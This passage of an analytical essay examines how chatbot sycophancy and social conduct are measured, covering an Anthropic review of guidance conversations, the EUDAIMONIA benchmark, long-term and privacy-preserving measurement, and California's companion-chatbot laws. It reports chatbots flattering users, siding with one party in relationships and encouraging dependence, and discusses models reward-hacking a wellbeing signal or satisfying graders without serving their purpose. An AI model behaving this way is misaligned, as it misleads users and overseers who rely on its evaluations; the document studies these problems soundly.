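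The episode is much weaker evidence that conduct review can predict harm. OpenAI decided the update was bad from early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and nobody measured whether it left people lonelier or more dependent. So the testers' opinion of the model's conduct matched only a later opinion of that conduct. OpenAI also doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they objected to half of all updates, being right about this one would mean little.

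### Grading conversations at scale

A few experts can't read millions of conversations, so companies automate the review. They write a standard that defines each fault, draw a sample of conversations, and have a classifier, usually another language model, apply the standard to each one. People then grade some of the same conversations to find out how often the classifier agrees with them.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes the company's review of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic drew a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A separate automatic grader then assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved,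 and spoke frankly.

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations. The rate was 38% when people asked about spirituality and 25% when they asked about relationships. A typical fault was agreeing that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about 1,100 of the roughly 3,400 sycophantic ones, more than any other topic.

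Anthropic thinks pressure from users is part of the reason Claude is more sycophantic in conversations about relationships. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other topics, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point to the sycophancy rate (6% of conversations × 9 percentage points), which is very little of the gap. The rest must come from something else, such as Claude having only one side of the story, or from pushback having a much stronger effect when the subject is a relationship.

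The figures also depend on how often the grader is wrong. If it catches a share s of the sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose, as an invented example, that it catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The measured overall rate of 9% would then correspond to a true rate of about 5%, the 25% for relationships to 27%, and the 38% for spirituality to 44%. Correcting for errors like these could almost halve the overall figure, but some topics would still be much worse than others.

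Anthropic's staff checked a small number of the grader's decisions by hand, but the company didn't report in its post how often they agreed with the grader. For privacy reasons, they read only conversations that users had sent in with the feedback button. Those conversations may be unusual, since people are more likely to press the button when a reply is very good or very bad.

### A benchmark for social behavior

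Outside researchers can't sample a company's private conversations, but they can give the same messages to many companies' models. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with 26 models, the latest from September 2026. They wrote a design code after consulting more than 30 psychologists, as well as safety staff at AI companies and lawyers involved in court cases over chatbots. Their benchmark tests nine of the code's rules, including rules against flattery, claiming to have feelings, posing as a replacement for human company, and using hooks to prolong a conversation.

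The researchers searched 3.2 million real conversations with ChatGPT for opening messages that had led it to break a rule. They found 322 and had language models write another 647 in the same style. They gave all the messages to three older models and recorded which rules those models broke. This produced 3,147 checks, each pairing a message with a rule the message might lead a model to break. Because the checks use only such messages, a score of 20% doesn't mean that a model breaks rules in a fifth of ordinary conversations.

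Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies. Because it might favour Anthropic's models, the researchers also had models from OpenAI and Google judge them. For five of the tested models, the table gives the percentage of checks each one failed, according to each judge.

| Judge | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-4o | Grok 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 19.5% | 28.5% | 40.2% | 67.9% |
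| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 19.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 26.0% | 41.2% | 44.3% | 70.6% |

All three judges rank the models in nearly the same order, so the benchmark is useful for comparing them. It is less suitable for setting a pass mark. If a regulator allowed models to fail up to 30% of checks, Claude Opus 5.5 would pass under two of the judges and fail badly under the third.

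A good overall score can also hide a decline on one rule. Claude Opus 5.5 failed slightly fewer checks than Claude Opus 4.7, but its failure rate on the rule about disclosing that it is an AI was 16 percentage points higher.

To test the judges, the researchers had each of 180 replies graded by two people. They agreed with each other 87% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them 82% of the time. On flattery, the people agreed with each other 90% of the time but with Claude only 70%. Two graders who guessed would agree about half the time, so 70% is a poor result, though it comes from only 20 replies. Judging whether praise is more than a message deserves is hard to automate.

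Single verdicts can also be unreliable. When the researchers reworded messages without changing their meaning, the verdict changed in 71 of 324 comparisons (22%). About half of the changes went in each direction, so they would largely cancel out in an average over thousands of checks. But a reviewer who tested a rule with one message could easily get the wrong answer.

### Harm that builds across acceptable replies

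Even a perfect grader could miss harm that no single reply causes. Suppose a woman talks to the warmer chatbot most evenings. On Monday she says she is tired, and it suggests a film. On Thursday she isn't sure about going to a party, and it tells her it's fine to stay in. Each reply is kind and reasonable, and a reviewer would pass every one, but after three months she has stopped seeing her friends.

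*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026), a paper by Google researchers and academic colleagues, gives a similar example. A user who mentions signs of depression ten times in one conversation may just be curious about it. If the same user mentions them once a week for ten weeks, the risk may be much higher. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to know how far apart the mentions were.

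The usual ways of sampling conversations hide such patterns. Reviewers who read a random 1% of conversations have about a 0.4% chance of seeing two or more of that user's ten sessions. Anthropic's sample contained no user twice. Sampling this way is sensible for estimating how often Claude flatters people, but it rules out finding anything that develops from one conversation to the next.

Reviewers have good reason to read further into each conversation. Huang and colleagues also tested models on 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine but a later one broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed fewer checks than GPT-4o on opening messages (31% against 40%), but it failed far more in these longer conversations (65% against 38%). A company that tested only first replies would have chosen the worse model for these longer conversations. But the conversations had at most five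 exchanges, and the later replies broke rules that a reviewer could recognise, so the results don't settle how to review the case of the woman who stays in, where no reply breaks a rule.

### Reading whole histories

A more direct approach is to sample users instead of conversations and read each user's dated history in order. The standard would then need rules about patterns across conversations. For example, a chatbot might fail if a user's hours with it had doubled over three months and it had never asked why, or if it had always supported the user's decisions to stay home. A reviewer could also notice omissions, such as the chatbot never asking about a friend who had stopped calling.

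Such rules are harder to write than a rule against flattery. A user's hours with a chatbot might double because of the chatbot itself, or because she has broken up with her partner and needs someone to talk to. The history also leaves out most of her life, including any conversations with other chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who don't mention a psychological problem may still have one.

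Reading histories also takes a lot of time, since a user who chats for ten minutes a day produces about 30 hours of conversation in six months. Companies would have to automate most of this reading. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models reasoned poorly about the passage of time, though newer models may be better at it.

### Simulated users and long-term measurements

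Before a release, when there are no conversation histories to review, a company can have a language model play the user. Huang and colleagues tried this with 270 conversations. After the chatbot's first reply, a simulated user that had not been given the rules sent three more messages. If the chatbot's first reply broke a rule, it broke the same rule again 82% of the time. It also broke the rule later in 46% of cases where its first reply had followed it.

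According to Mitchell and colleagues, most simulations cover only a few sessions, drift into unrealistic situations over longer periods, and can fall back on stereotypes about the people they imitate. They also can't reveal a risk that is missing from the simulator's training data. These problems probably matter less for reviewing conduct than for forecasting loneliness. To find out whether a chatbot becomes clingy by the fiftieth session, a company only needs a simulated user that keeps talking plausibly.

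Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to measure changes in people directly, by collecting conversations that span months along with the same users' answers to established questionnaires on matters such as loneliness and dependence. Researchers could then learn which patterns in the text come before a change in the person, and reviewers could look for those patterns in new conversations. The paper reports no experiment, but the data it proposes would provide the evidence now missing for a standard that covers whole histories.

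Their proposal to use the measurements in training is riskier. They suggest that developers estimate users' psychological state from what they write and reward the model when that state is good. A chatbot trained this way could learn to get people to write cheerfully, which is the kind of multi-step reward hacking that MONA is meant to prevent. It would be safer to use the measurements to revise the standard and to keep them out of the reward.

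### Privacy

Reviewing people's whole chat histories intrudes on their privacy far more than reviewing single conversations. One conversation might reveal that a man is arguing with his wife, while six months of them could reveal his health, his debts and the names of his friends, even if the company removes his own name. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking people for consent repeatedly during a long study, because someone who signs a consent form in January can't know what he will tell the chatbot in May.

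They also suggest local differential privacy, which adds random errors to each person's data before it leaves their device. In a simple version, software on the user's phone checks whether the chatbot flattered them that week. It reports the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. The company can't trust any one report, but it knows the error rate and can correct the average. It would need about 12 times as many users to measure a true rate of 9% as precisely as it could with unaltered reports.

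A company with millions of users can manage that. But the method protects people by making individual reports unreliable, so the company can't use it to identify which user is in trouble. To help the person who has mentioned depression for ten weeks, the company has to examine that person's conversations.

### Learning to satisfy the reviewer

A model can learn to meet a standard used in its training without behaving as the developers intended. Anthropic tried to reduce sycophancy by writing artificial relationship problems, having Claude answer each one twice, and having another copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles. It then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Claude Opus 4.6 on relationship questions.

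The improvement is probably real, at least in part, because it also appeared on topics that the new training data didn't cover. But Claude graded the answers in training and also did the study's automated grading. If Claude overlooks some kinds of flattery, training wouldn't discourage them and the test wouldn't find them. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the change came from the new training data, because the models differ in many other ways.

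Huang and colleagues have better evidence on this point. They published their opening messages in May 2026 but kept the 229 longer conversations private. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came out in September and did best on both sets, so their developers can't have got these results just by training on the published messages. All three judges also ranked these two models highest, so the models probably hadn't just learned to exploit one judge's weaknesses.

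A model could still follow every rule in the code without serving the code's purpose. For example, it could stop telling a user that it missed her but still be so agreeable that she prefers it to her friends. Adding more judges wouldn't reveal this, because they would all apply the same rules. Someone would have to find out how the model's users are doing.

### Which rules depend on evidence about effects

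Some rules, such as the one against claiming to be human, rest on honesty and don't need evidence that breaking them harms users. One way to identify such rules is to ask whether people would keep them even if a large trial found that breaking them helped users. A rule against warmth, by contrast, would have no purpose if warmer chatbots turned out to leave people with more friends.

| Rule | Main justification | Evidence about effects |
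| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't claim to be human | Honesty | The rule doesn't depend on it |
| Don't encourage self-harm | Duty not to help someone come to serious harm | Individual cases, since a trial would be unethical |
| Don't flatter | Honesty and expected effects | Agreeable chatbots slightly lowered adults' social satisfaction within three weeks |
| Don't be too warm | Expected effects | Friendly chatbots increased attachment, with no detectable effect on health in four weeks |
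| Limit children's daily use | Expected effects | Adults were less lonely after two weeks without AI, but nobody in that trial tested a daily limit |

Reviewers can judge only some flattery without knowing its effects. Telling someone that a bad business plan is brilliant is dishonest whatever happens next. Praising a decent plan a little too much isn't clearly dishonest, so the case for a rule against it depends on how such praise affects people over time.

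Huang and colleagues base their code partly on a small number of lawsuits over suicides and sexual relationships with chatbots, which they concede are too few to establish the risk statistically. They argue that companies commonly recall other products after only a few deaths. They also cite psychological research in which flattery, agreement and sharing personal details made people like each other more. This research supports the belief that such behavior creates attachment, but doesn't show that attachment to a chatbot does harm. Huang and colleagues don't claim that a single bad reply hurts anyone, and describe what they measure as precursors of harm.

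The difference between moral and empirical rules matters when new evidence arrives. A company that finds no effect of chatbot warmth on loneliness after a year should consider relaxing its limit on warmth, but finding no such effect from lies would be no reason to allow them. If a standard doesn't record the reason for each rule, reviewers may drop a moral rule for lack of data or keep an empirical one long after the data have contradicted it.

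### Chatbot laws in California

California has passed two laws that regulate how companion chatbots behave. The first, SB 243, became law in October 2025. It requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if they might reasonably think it was human, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). For users it knows to be minors, a company must also give reminders at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexual content.

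From July 2027, the law requires companies to submit an annual report covering only their procedures and the number of times they referred users to a crisis service. The number of referrals is hard to interpret because it can rise when more users are in crisis or when the company gets better at recognising them. It also doesn't show what happened to users afterwards. Companies must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

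The second law, SB 1119, goes much further for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Its short title is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after interacting with ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reads much like a standard for conduct review. From 1 July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

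- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using flattery that is "disproportionate to the context"
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship

By default, chatbots must also limit children to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and must not remember earlier conversations. Only parents can change these settings.

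SB 1119 also deletes the special rules for minors in SB 243. It sets no later date for the deletion, so under California's usual timetable those rules would end on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the new rules begin. During those six months, neither law would require companies to remind children to take breaks.

The ban on disproportionate flattery will be difficult to enforce, since Huang's automated judges agreed with people least when judging this kind of flattery. Huang's benchmark also isn't designed for children, because it draws on a collection of conversations that excludes those identified as coming from minors.

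Neither law requires companies to collect data on how users fare over time. SB 1119 comes closer, because it defines the harms that companies must assess, including severe psychological harm, by what happens to the child. Independent auditors must describe how a company tested its protective measures, but the company could rely on test conversations. The company must also test its safety settings with real children and parents, but only to check whether they can find and use the settings. Children can sue over actual harm, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. A small rise in loneliness among many children would therefore not give any of them grounds to sue.

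In its analysis of a companion bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee called the full effects of turning to AI instead of people "unknown". But the law has no equivalent of the follow-up studies that the FDA can order for medical devices.

Companies must assess the risks of a new or substantially modified chatbot before they release it, when they can't yet have six-month results for it. They could include results from users of earlier models. But the law requires a summary of "any evaluation" of each harm, so a company that has never followed its users over time would have no such results to include.
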